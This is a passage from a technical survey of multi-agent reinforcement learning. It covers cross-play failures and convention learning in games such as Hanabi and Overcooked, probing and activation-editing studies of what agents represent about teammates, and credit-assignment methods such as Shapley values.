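A Hanabi team earns one point for each card it adds to the stacks, up to 25. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. If a player plays a wrong card, the team loses one of its three lives, and under the usual scoring, a team that loses all three gets zero.

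Two newer methods don't need a known list of symmetries. Muglich and colleagues train transformations that turn one high-scoring policy into another, then use them in other-play. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary IPPO with a larger entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random during training. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action.

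The table gives average scores in the two-player game. SAD is an earlier self-play method.

| Method | Source | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | Hu and colleagues (2020) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | Same | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | Hu and colleagues (2021) | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | Same | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| IPPO | Muglich and colleagues | 24.04 | 4.02 |
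| IPPO with other-play, known symmetries | Same | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| IPPO with other-play, learned symmetries | Same | 23.74 | 21.64 |
| IPPO, entropy coefficient 0.01 | Forkel and colleagues | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| IPPO, entropy coefficient 0.05 | Same | 24.48 | 24.45 |

Apart from level 1 of off-belief learning, the methods' self-play scores are all within a point of each other, but their cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 24.45. Comparisons between studies are rough because the networks and training settings differ. For example, the two IPPO baselines have similar self-play scores but very different cross-play scores.

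With a slightly different network, high-entropy training reached 24.46, compared with a previous best of 24.30. The effect was even larger with four players, where low-entropy teams scored 24.59 in self-play and 0.31 in cross-play, while the best high-entropy teams scored 24.55 in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play.

Forkel and colleagues also prove that if the entropy bonus is large enough, training reaches the same joint policy from any starting point. Unlike the convergence theorems discussed earlier, this result establishes which policy training will find, but it assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and a separate probability for each action after each history. An earlier version of the theorem also covered finite steps with sampled gradients, but the researchers withdrew that part after finding a mistake in the proof.

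The policy that all runs reach may also be poor. In the doorway game, a large enough bonus makes both robots go with the same probability. That probability is below 1/2, because waiting is the better choice against a partner that goes half the time. If each robot then takes its most probable action, both always wait. Self-play and cross-play both earn zero reward, so there is no gap between them. Similarly, in the card game Yokai, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

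### Unfamiliar situations and incompatible conventions

Agents with compatible conventions can still score poorly in cross-play if a new partner leads them into situations they never met in training. Gessler and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the pet game in which Alice can press any of several buttons. Whichever button she presses, the number of the bulb that lights up is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob could always guess correctly by checking whether the number is odd or even, but agents trained by self-play fail with new partners because they have only learned about the buttons their own partner presses.

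To measure this effect in the original Overcooked, they trained agents further, starting from situations that had come up in games between separately trained agents. Each agent still trained only with its own partner. In the three kitchens with a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores, the gap fell from 61 to 8 points, from 104 to 44 and from 118 to 71. They conclude that the gap came mostly from unfamiliar situations. This is convincing for the first kitchen, but in the third, more than half the gap remained.

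They designed the new kitchens in OvercookedV2 so that familiarity with more situations wouldn't be enough. In one, only one cook sees the recipe. That cook can pay to show it to the other or use an arbitrary signal for free, much like Alice in the pet game. The scores there were:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 | −55 |
| Self-play with extra starting situations | 156 | −17 |
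| Other-play | 122 | 4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 | 46 |

Fictitious co-play trains an agent to work with a varied group of self-play agents, including earlier versions of those agents. It had the highest cross-play score, but this was still far below what ordinary teams scored with their own partners. When paired with unfamiliar partners, self-play agents sometimes stopped moving or kept delivering the wrong dish.

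Muglich and colleagues tested their learned symmetries in the same kitchen. The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, while the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mainly because the agents became worse with their own partners.

### How well cross-play predicts performance with strangers

Cross-play usually pairs agents trained with one research group's code, but real partners may be people or agents from different companies. Wolski and colleagues tested part of the effect of this difference by training other-play agents for Yokai with 11 variants of the code, which differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule. In cross-play, agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 and agents from different variants averaged 4.85. Varying only the seed therefore seems to be a fair test for this method and game, although all the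 agents used the same basic algorithm.

Agreement between training runs is weaker evidence that an agent will play well with people. Level 4 of off-belief learning scored 23.76 in cross-play but 16.76 with a bot trained to imitate people. That was still much better than SAD and other-play, which scored 0.83 and 8.55 with the same bot. In a small test with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers more human-like test partners for Hanabi, built from over 100,000 human games.

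Several methods from 2026 train agents to infer more about an unfamiliar partner or expose them to more varied behaviour:

- Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, train an agent to estimate where a hidden partner is and how it tends to behave. Their method had the highest average score among those they compared on all three of their benchmarks.
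- Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, block certain states during training so that agents meet a wider range of imperfect partners. They report strong results with human partners as well.
- *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) has agents infer a partner's intent and adapt to it. Its argument is that one fixed, general strategy is easy to learn but can prevent an agent from learning to adapt.

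The studies used different benchmarks, so their results don't establish which approach is best.

### Conventions decoded in Hanabi

A cross-play score can show that two teams have different habits, but to identify those habits researchers need to compare what the agents do in particular situations. Hu and colleagues recorded how often each action followed each hint over 1,000 games. One SAD agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Other-play didn't remove every such code. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-play didn't discourage this rule because relabelling the colours leaves it unchanged.

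Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, use a more exact method. Before each play, they calculate the probability that the card will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. They then subtract the actual failure rate from the average predicted rate to get the convention gap, which is positive when players fail less often than the literal information predicts. The gap was 1.6 percentage points for level 1 of off-belief learning, 21.7 for level 5 and 26.2 for experienced human players from an online community.

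The agents evidently treat a colour hint about a card as a sign that the card is playable. This rule accounts for about three-quarters of the gap at level 5. When a player plays a card immediately after receiving a colour hint about it, the play fails only 0.8% of the time, compared with the 41.1% predicted from the literal information.

The human players also used a convention that the agents almost never used, in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play another. When people played a card that had received no hint, right after a colour hint about a different card, the play failed 5.7% of the time, compared with a predicted 69.6%. The players' community publishes and teaches its conventions, so these results may not apply to casual players.

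A player who happens to give hints about playable cards would also produce a positive gap, so the gap doesn't prove there is a convention. Fukushima and Puphal therefore changed the level 5 agents' behaviour directly. When they stopped the agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, but the agents played many of the same cards a turn later. Forbidding them from ever playing a card known only by its colour lowered the score by 5.77 points. This is good evidence that the agents rely on the rule.

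How much a convention contributed to the gap was a poor guide to its importance. Blocking the eight largest categories of play one at a time reduced the score by a total of 0.77 points, while blocking them all together reduced it by 1.84, probably because the agents could substitute another signal when only one category was blocked. An analyst who disabled one signal at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered much.

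The method requires calculating exactly what the literal information implies. This is possible in Hanabi because the rules and the deck are known, but it would be much harder for robots with cameras.

### Why an explanation has to include the partners

Some facts about an agent don't depend on its partners. If a Hanabi agent always plays a card after a colour hint about it, we can establish this by testing the agent alone on many different histories. But whether the hint means "this card is playable" depends on when the partner gives it. With a partner that hints colours to protect valuable cards, the same agent would play cards it should keep, and could lose the game.

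The same weights can be safe in one team and harmful in another. A robot that always goes through a doorway without waiting is safe if its teammates wait, but could collide with a teammate that does the same. A correct explanation of how one team works therefore wouldn't justify moving the robot to another. Retraining one agent also creates a new team, even if the other agents' weights stay the same.

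Explanations of individual agents are still useful if they describe each agent's conventions precisely enough to compare them. One SAD agent uses a colour hint to request a discard, and another responds to the same hint by playing a card. Someone who knew both conventions could predict the failure before pairing the agents.

### The case for conventions in a fixed team

A low cross-play score isn't necessarily a defect if the agents will only work with their training partners, because conventions are often the most efficient way to coordinate. The free light code in the pet game earns twice as much as showing Bob the pet, and the best doorway teams need a convention about who goes. In Hanabi with four or five players, *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) describes hand-written programs that average more than 24 points by using an agreed code in which each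 hint carries information for every player at once. A fixed team has no reason to give up such a code just because it would be useless to a stranger.

People also rely on conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, and teach them so that strangers can coordinate. Designers could do the same by publishing a team's conventions and training new agents to follow them, but they would first have to work out which conventions the team had learned or choose them in advance.

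How much compatibility training reduces self-play reward also varies between tasks. In two-player Hanabi, high-entropy training lowered self-play reward by only 0.03 points and raised cross-play reward by 9 points. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen described above, every method that substantially improved cross-play also reduced self-play, except training with extra starting situations, which still left the cross-play score negative. If a team in such a task will never change, it may be better to accept the gap between self-play and cross-play.

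## What the networks represent about teammates, and whether they use it

With familiar partners, an agent that keeps track of its teammates may behave just like one that follows a convention and ignores them, so some researchers examine the networks' activations. These often carry information about an agent's teammates, such as where they are heading or how fast they work. There is less evidence that agents use this information, and the best evidence comes from experiments that alter the activations. Nobody appears to have worked out the full procedure by which a cooperative team chooses its actions.

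### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple linear model that researchers train to read a chosen fact out of a network's internal activations. Suppose the fact is which of three landmarks a teammate will end up at. The procedure is:

1. Train the team as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Run many episodes. At a chosen time step, record the activations of one agent's hidden layer as a vector g, and label it with the landmark that the teammate later reached.
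3. Give the probe one weight vector wₖ for each landmark k. The probe's score for the landmark is lₖ = wₖ · g, and its answer is the landmark with the highest score.
4. Fit these weights on some of the episodes and measure the probe's accuracy on the rest.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful model could work out the fact from raw information in the layer. A linear probe can only weight the activations and add them up, so if it does well, the layer must already hold the fact in a fairly explicit form.

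A linear probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because the layer may still contain the information. Suppose a layer has two units that are each on or off, and the probe is trained to detect whether exactly one of them is on. The units fully determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them separates the two cases.

### Controls, and information that goes unused

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used several controls when they probed an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They trained the same kind of probe on the raw observations, to check that the network had added something beyond its input. They also used small probes, the smallest with 160 weights, which left little room for memorising the data.

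Bush and colleagues also controlled for unbalanced answers. Their probes predicted in which of four directions the agent would next push a box off a given square, or that it never would, and "never" was correct for many squares. If it were correct for 90% of them, a probe that always predicted "never" would be 90% accurate. They therefore used the macro F1 score. Each answer gets a score based on how often the probe is right when it predicts that answer and what share of the true cases it finds, and these scores are averaged with equal weight. The probe that always predicts "never" would score only 0.19.

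Even a probe that passes these controls shows only that the information is present. Take the doorway robot that always goes, and suppose its last hidden layer has two units. The activation h₁ is always 1, h₂ is the distance to the door, and the robot goes whenever

3 · h₁ + 0 · h₂ > 0

A probe can read the distance perfectly from h₂, but the robot goes at any distance.

A probe may also succeed by reading something correlated with the fact. If robots A and B always go to different doors, a probe could predict B's destination from A's network only because the network represents A's own destination.

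### Reading teammates' targets

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) is an early study of this kind. It used MADDPG, a policy gradient method with central critics, to train agents on the particle-environment task in which three agents have to cover three landmarks. Each agent observed its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. The policies had two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory.

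At each of an episode's 25 steps, a probe predicted which landmark each agent would be covering at the end. Its predictions for teammates were 50–70% accurate when based on the first hidden layer, compared with 33% for guessing. Predictions based on the raw observations or the second hidden layer were less accurate. Accuracy was above chance from the first step and rose during the episode. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the second layer is used more for choosing the agent's own action and so loses some of the information about teammates.

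These figures come from agents trained with a modified method, because ordinary training had made the probe's task too easy. In one ordinarily trained team, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which each landmark had exactly one agent, so a probe could predict that agent's target almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. Matiisen and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the agents in every training episode, which prevented the agents from settling on fixed landmarks.

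The result is good evidence that the first layer makes teammates' likely targets easier to read. It is weaker evidence that the agents "model intentions", for two reasons:

- An agent's own target was generally easier to read than its teammates'. If the agents always chose different landmarks, anyone who knew one agent's target could guess a teammate's correctly half the time. Accuracy near 50% could therefore reflect the agent's own plan, although accuracy near 70% would need something more.
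- Even an untrained hidden layer combines its inputs in nonlinear ways, which can make a fact such as "the nearest landmark" easier to read. The study compared the hidden layers with observations, actions and random noise, but not with an untrained network.

Matiisen and colleagues also paired trained agents with two partners that always went to fixed landmarks. When agent 3 from the ordinary team had partners that left landmark 3 free, the three agents covered every landmark in 78% of episodes. This fell to 5% when the partners left landmark 1 free and 2% when they left landmark 2 free. The agent could see where its partners were, but it didn't adapt. Agents trained with shuffling did about as well with fixed partners as with trained ones. This would be expected if they used the information the probes had found, but the researchers didn't alter any activations to check.

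### Partner speed in Overcooked

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a stronger reason to learn about its partner. In their version of Overcooked, partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. For each of these subtasks, a partner had to wait a certain number of time steps between actions, which was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 for training partners and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 for test partners.

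The agent couldn't observe these numbers, but it had an extra action for choosing its partner's subtask. To choose well, it had to find out what the partner was good at. The agent was a recurrent network with a hidden state of 128 numbers. Its reward came from delivering soup and, early in training, from some intermediate steps as well. The partners followed fixed policies, so only the agent learned.

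The three comparison agents were a feed-forward agent without memory, a recurrent agent that trained with only one partner, and a recurrent agent that trained with varied partners but couldn't direct them. With unfamiliar partners in five kitchens, the full agent outperformed the feed-forward and single-partner agents. It was also better at giving partners the subtask they were faster at.

Mon-Williams and colleagues then probed the three recurrent agents. They collected hidden states from episodes with 46 partners in each kitchen and averaged them from the start of each episode up to various times t. For each t, they trained a separate probe to predict the partner's speed at one subtask from this average. At the start of the episodes, the probes did no better than one trained on random numbers. Accuracy rose for all three agents as they gained experience of their partner. It was highest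 for the full agent and lowest for the agent that couldn't direct its partner.

The rise over time suggests that the information came from interacting with the partner. The single-partner agent never had to tell partners apart during training, but its hidden states still revealed their speeds, and did so better than those of the agent that couldn't direct varied partners. Some of the information must therefore be a by-product of remembering what happened in the kitchen.

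Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner modelling emerges when agents can influence their partner's behaviour. This is plausible, since knowing a partner's speed is most useful to an agent that assigns the work. It also fits the Prediction Game, where Tessera and colleagues found that agents' actions depended more on their histories when they had to infer their partners' behaviour. But an agent that directs its partner also has to represent its own instructions, which depend on the partner's speed if the agent performs well. It may also see different events, because its instructions change what happens. Researchers could control for the difference in events by feeding the same recorded episodes to all three networks before probing them.

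The probe test was also somewhat lenient. For each combination of partner speeds, 16 of the 20 runs went into the probe's training set and four into its test set, so a probe could do well by recognising a particular partner's effect on the hidden state. Holding out whole combinations of speeds would be a stricter test of whether the network represents speed in general.

Two further experiments looked at adaptation:

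- **Switching partners.** Halfway through a 600-step episode, the researchers replaced a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients with one that was fast at serving. The agent had met such switches in training. The rate of soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent moved most of the partner's time to the other subtask. The hidden states came to resemble those from episodes with the new type of partner throughout.
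- **Blind agents.** These agents observed only their own grid cell, location, orientation and held objects. Their partners acted at random to varying degrees. Agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

The switching experiment is good behavioural evidence that the agent uses its experience with the current partner. The blind agents' scores are less conclusive, because an agent that trained with unreliable partners may have learned to do more of the work itself, whoever its partner is.

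None of these experiments altered the hidden state. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a useful test: start a new episode with the hidden state from the end of an earlier one and see whether the agent adapts faster to the same partner. Another useful test would be to give the agent a hidden state from an episode with a different partner. If it then assigned tasks as though it were still working with that partner, that would show that the stored information affects its decisions.

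Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, argue that recurrent hidden states give limited insight into decisions. To avoid having to interpret them, they propose a policy built from readable concepts.

### Units for holding back and going ahead

An activation intervention alters a trained network's internal activations to see how its behaviour changes. The simplest kind sets chosen units to zero. Other kinds replace an activation with one from a different situation, or shift it in a chosen direction.

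Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, applied this to pairs of agents that had learned to wait for each other. The agents, separated by a barrier in an 8-by-8 grid, each had to visit a "nose poke" location and then a water location. They earned a reward only if both poked within two time steps of each other, and they lost points for poking alone and for taking time. Both locations moved after every successful trial, so the agents couldn't succeed by repeating a fixed route.

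Each agent had its own recurrent network with 256 units and trained with PPO. Its input included both agents' positions and both poke locations. The agents first learned to poke and drink independently, then learned to do so together, and finally trained with a pool of different partners. They learned to pause or move back when the partner was farther from its poke location. When the researchers removed the partner's position from the input, successful trials dropped sharply. The same change had no effect on agents that had only learned to work independently.

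Jiang and colleagues then looked for units whose activity followed the agents' distances from their poke locations:

- **Hold units** were active when the agent was close and its partner was far away.
- **Proceed units** were active when both agents were close.

Both kinds were more common after cooperative training. The researchers ranked them by how strongly they correlated with these distances and set up to 40 of them to zero in each agent's network. The effects were:

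| Units set to zero | Total pokes | Successful trials | Pokes without the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed units | Down 73% | Down | No increase |
| Hold units | Little change | Down | Up |
| The same number of random units | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The researchers removed enough random units to match the activity lost with the hold or proceed units, and this still had little effect.

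This is the strongest evidence discussed here that agents use information about a partner. A probe could have found the distances in the network, but it couldn't have shown that removing hold units would make agents poke too early. The agents still poked about as often but timed their pokes worse, so they hadn't just stopped functioning.

The proceed units are harder to interpret. Removing them mostly stopped the agents from poking, which might mean that the agents could no longer recognise a good moment to cooperate. But removing units that help an agent reach its poke location for any reason could have the same effect. Testing the altered agents on the independent version of the task would help distinguish between these explanations.

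The network's equations show how to go further. Ignoring constant terms, the hidden state and the action scores are

hₜ = ReLU(W_in · xₜ + W_rec · hₜ₋₁) and aₜ = W_act · hₜ

where xₜ is the input and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Setting unit j to zero immediately changes the score of action k by −W_act[k, j] · hⱼ. If that weight is zero, the unit has no direct influence on the action, however much information it carries. It may still matter at later steps through the recurrent weights W_rec. Tracing both routes would help explain why removing a unit has the effect it does.

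### Activity shared between agents

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) studied two networks together in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, published in *Nature*. They trained an "explorer" to visit new tiles and a "chaser" to block it by colliding with it. These agents had opposed goals, so they weren't a cooperative team, but the study also found shared activity in three other environments with different mixes of cooperation and competition.

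To find shared activity, let X and Y be the two agents' activations over time, with one row for each time step. The method chooses a direction u for one agent and v for the other, each of length 1, to maximise

covariance(Xu, Yv)

The method finds one pattern of activity in each network, chosen so that the two rise and fall together as much as possible. It then looks for further pairs at right angles to those already found, and keeps the pairs that are more strongly correlated than pairs found in shuffled data. Zhang and colleagues call these shared dimensions.

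Trained chasers and explorers had several shared dimensions. Agents that were rewarded only for exploring had almost none, even if they could see as much as the others, so simply viewing the same scene wasn't enough to produce them. The researchers then removed the ten main shared dimensions from the chaser's activations just before it chose each action:

h′ = h − Σₖ (uₖ · h) uₖ

The chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of random activity didn't significantly reduce these social behaviours.

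Zhang and colleagues conclude that the components underlying shared activity are crucial to social interaction. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show that the match between the two networks matters in itself. The two networks would be correlated just because the chaser has to track the explorer and the explorer's own network represents where the explorer is going. Removing the shared dimensions may simply stop the chaser from using information about its target.

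Agents' networks can also be correlated because the agents share a goal. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) relies on this when it uses mutual information between agents' hidden states to look for groups with common reward targets. Correlated activity in a cooperative team could therefore come from a shared goal, from agents tracking each other, or from both.

### How far the parallel with mice goes

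Both studies compared their agents with mice. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, pairs of mice had to poke their noses into ports within 0.75 seconds of each other to get water. Like the agents, successful mice waited for their partner. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in social decisions, responded to the partner's position and to decisions to hold back or go ahead. Silencing the region for one second before a poke made success less likely, while silencing it afterwards had no such effect.

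Zhang and colleagues found dimensions of neural activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex that are shared between interacting mice. They suggest that shared neural dynamics are a general property of interacting neural systems. Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest that the principles they describe are fundamental requirements for any intelligent system that cooperates in real time.

These conclusions go further than the parallels between mice and agents support. In the poking task, an agent can't succeed reliably without responding to where its partner is, so any successful network must use information about the partner. Mice and agents both face this requirement, so finding such information in both doesn't show that they meet it with the same mechanism.

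Cooperation does not always require this either. Blind agents did nearly as well as sighted ones in the Prediction Game by following a convention. Jiang and colleagues moved the poke locations partly to prevent such solutions. Their findings are therefore most relevant to tasks where agents must respond to each other as they act.

The interventions and their effects also differed. The researchers removed particular units they had identified in the artificial agents, but silenced general populations of neurons in the mice. They say the causal role of specific representations in the mice remains to be tested. Longer-lasting drug-based silencing reduced the mice's successful trials without changing the number of misses, whereas removing hold units from the agents increased misses. Kao and Hong were senior researchers on both studies, so replication by other groups, with other species and tasks,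 would strengthen the case for a general principle.

### Editing features in a quadrotor team

Single units can be hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these by rewriting the activations as a list of features, only a few of which should be active at once. An encoder turns the activations x into features f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original. Training minimises

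‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σⱼ |fⱼ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises feature activity, with λ setting the balance. The features are unlabelled, so researchers still have to find out what each one responds to and what it does.

In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to change how a team of eight simulated quadrotors flew. All eight used the same policy, which had learned to reach goals without hitting obstacles or each other. Each robot observed its own state, its goal, nearby obstacles and its two nearest neighbours. The researchers kept the policy's weights fixed and edited a layer of 30 activations that combined this information.

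In one task, they wanted two groups of four robots to fly in squares. They selected the features that correlated most consistently with how square a group was. A second, smaller policy then learned by reinforcement learning to edit each selected feature at every step:

f′ⱼ = mⱼ · fⱼ + cⱼ

The multiplier mⱼ and the offset cⱼ could change with the situation. The table compares this method with alternatives in 1,000 test environments. The formation error measures how much the distances between robots differ from those in the desired square, so zero is perfect.

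| Method | Formation error | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.280 | 99.5% |
| Autoencoder inserted, no edits | 0.284 | 99.1% |
| Fixed shift along one feature | 0.466 | 22.3% |
| Edits calculated from a linear probe | 0.315 | 95.8% |
| Learned corrections to the motor commands | 0.247 | 94.6% |
| Retraining the original policy's weights | 0.199 | 93.5% |
| Learned edits to all 30 activations | 0.797 | 66.6% |
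| Learned feature edits, offsets only | 0.096 | 76.4% |
| Learned feature edits, full method | 0.086 | 98.5% |

The full method had by far the best combination of formation and safety. Inserting the autoencoder without edits changed little, so the improvement came from the edits. The researchers also ran the system on real quadrotors, and the quadrotors stayed closer together than they did under the original policy. The researchers give no formal guarantee of safety or stability.

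This is an impressive way to control the team, but it provides less evidence about what the original policy represents. The editing policy received its own information about teammates and was trained on a reward for flying in squares, so it could have coordinated the formation itself. In that case, editing the features would be useful for controlling the team even if the original network had no representation of a square.

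In another experiment, Das and colleagues placed surveillance cameras in the room and trained the editing policy to avoid them. Its edits reduced total sightings of the robots from 3,597 to 1,151 per episode. The original policy had never encountered cameras and received no information about them, so it can't have contained a ready-made plan for avoiding them. Producing a behaviour by editing activations therefore doesn't show that the network already represented it.

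The comparison with editing all 30 activations removed both the autoencoder and the selection of relevant features, so it does not separate their effects. Editing a random selection of features would show whether the correlations had identified the right ones.

### Following an intervention through the team

An intervention on one agent affects its teammates, because they see and respond to what it does, and their responses can hide the intervention's effect. Suppose that at the doorway, robot A normally waits, and robot B decides what to do just after seeing A's choice. If we silence the activations that make A wait, A goes. B sees this and waits, so the team still earns 1. From the reward alone, we might conclude that the silenced activations did nothing.

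In a simulator, researchers can separate the effects by running the same episode in three ways, with the same random events each time:

| Run | A | B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Waits | Goes | 1 |
| A edited, B repeats its recorded action | Goes | Goes | −1 |
| A edited, B free to respond | Goes | Waits | 1 |

The direct effect of the edit is −2, the difference between the first two runs. B's response adds 2, so the total effect is zero. The total effect describes what this team will do, while the direct effect indicates what could go wrong with a partner that doesn't respond.

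Teammates can also amplify the effect of an activation edit. If an edit makes one quadrotor swerve, its neighbours may swerve too, and two of them may collide even if the edited quadrotor avoids them all. Das and colleagues point out that activation edits change a policy's future observations as well as its current action. In a team, the edits also change other agents' observations.

The studies described above mostly measured the total effects of their interventions. After Zhang and colleagues altered the chaser, the distance between the agents grew, but some of the increase may have come from the explorer moving away more easily. Jiang and colleagues set units to zero in each agent's network and reported results for the pair, so their results don't separate an agent's own errors from its partner's reactions to them. Replaying the partner's recorded actions would help separate these effects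 in both cases.

### The comparison with Sokoban

Research on single agents has come closer to recovering an algorithm. In Sokoban, an agent has to push boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a Sokoban agent whose recurrent network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. They used probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The probes did far better with the activations than with the raw observations.

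Across the whole board, the probes' outputs formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these plans grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and saw the agent replace routes that turned out to be blocked. When they altered the activations that represented a plan, the agent formed and carried out a different one. Probing, observing the computation and intervening together provide much stronger evidence than probing alone.

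Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, used the weights of a Sokoban network to explain part of how it builds and revises a plan. Certain groups of activations, called path channels, each represent pushing a box in one direction. The weights between these channels encode how each move changes a position, and they extend a path from one square to the next. Obstacles create negative values that spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can develop.

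No study appears to have done this for a cooperative team. Jiang and colleagues come closest in some respects, since they found units that matter for waiting and going ahead, but they didn't show how the weights calculate the two distances, compare them and turn the result into an action. A full account would also have to explain how the two agents' procedures fit together, for instance what stops them from waiting for each other indefinitely.

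Teams are harder to analyse than single agents, partly because it is less clear what to look for. Researchers can guess from Sokoban's rules that a good player will represent future moves, and the board gives them an obvious place to look. In Hanabi, a team might use a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but researchers couldn't guess this from the rules and might never think to probe for it.

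Poupart and colleagues discuss sparse autoencoders, automated searches for circuits and replacing activations mainly as future directions for multi-agent learning, and warn that such methods can produce illusions of understanding. One safeguard is to use a proposed algorithm to predict what the team will do in situations that weren't used to find the algorithm, including episodes with an unfamiliar partner, and then run the team to check.

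## Methods that explain a team's behaviour to people

Most people who work alongside a team of agents, or decide whether to deploy one, can't examine its activations. Several methods therefore make policies easier to understand. Some describe a team after training, while others change the networks before training so that people can read part of each decision.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
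|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and other importance measures | The team's returns when other behaviour replaces some agents' policies | A number for each agent |
| Summaries and question answering | Recorded episodes | A diagram of tasks, or a sentence |
| Policy extraction | The network's actions in many situations | A simpler policy, such as a decision tree |
| Concept bottlenecks | A redesigned network, sometimes with labelled training data | Named quantities that the network computes at each step |
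| Interaction terms | A redesigned mixing network | A number for each agent or group |

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network uses to choose its actions. Suppose robot A always goes through the doorway before robot B, and an operator watches an episode in which A happens to be nearer to the door. "A went because it was nearer" is plausible and fits the episode, but it is unfaithful because A would have gone first anyway. The operator would discover this only by using the explanation to predict what happens in a new situation, such as one where B is nearer.

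### Credit for individual agents

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides a team's result among its members. Let v(S) be the expected return when only the agents in group S follow their trained policies. In a team of n agents, agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i. Equivalently, the agents join one at a time in a random order, and φᵢ is the average change in return when i joins. The shares add up to the full team's return minus the return with no trained agents.

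Something has to act in place of an agent that hasn't joined, and the choice can determine the answer. Take the doorway team in which A always goes and B always waits:

| An absent robot... | Return with neither | With A only | With B only | With both | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always waits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| goes half the time | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
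| always goes | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the middle row, A changes the return by −0.25 if it joins first and by +0.5 if it joins second, for an average of 0.125. A gets all the credit in the top row and none in the bottom row, although the team is the same. All three rows are correct, but they compare the team with different alternatives, so a Shapley value means little without a description of the replacement.

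A replacement can also take the remaining agents into situations they never met in training, so part of an agent's share may reflect how poorly its teammates handle those situations. The method also becomes computationally demanding as teams grow, since ten agents form 1,024 groups and twenty form over a million. Poupart and colleagues suggest looking for methods that need less computation, such as tracing an output's relevance backwards through the network.

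*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures an agent's importance by how much the team's return would change if that agent acted at random. Testing every combination of agents and time steps would take too long, so the method trains a second set of agents, called masking agents. At each step, a masking agent decides whether to replace its target's action with a random one. Training rewards it for masking often and for keeping the team's return close to the original. If it rarely masks its target in some situation, the method counts the target as important there.

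Across seven tasks, this method's explanations scored 11% to 118% higher on fidelity than those of three alternatives. Attacks on the agents it ranked as important were 14% to 289% more effective than attacks guided by the alternatives. The attacks are a useful check on the ranking because disrupting the most important agents should harm the team's performance most.

Masking can still mislead when agents are interchangeable. If either of two robots could do a job alone, the method may learn to mask one and keep the other. The masked robot would look unimportant, although the team would depend on it if the other broke down. Shapley values would be equal for two such robots. Neither measure shows what an agent responds to, so even an accurate ranking does little to help predict how the agent will act with a new partner.

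### Summaries of what the agents did

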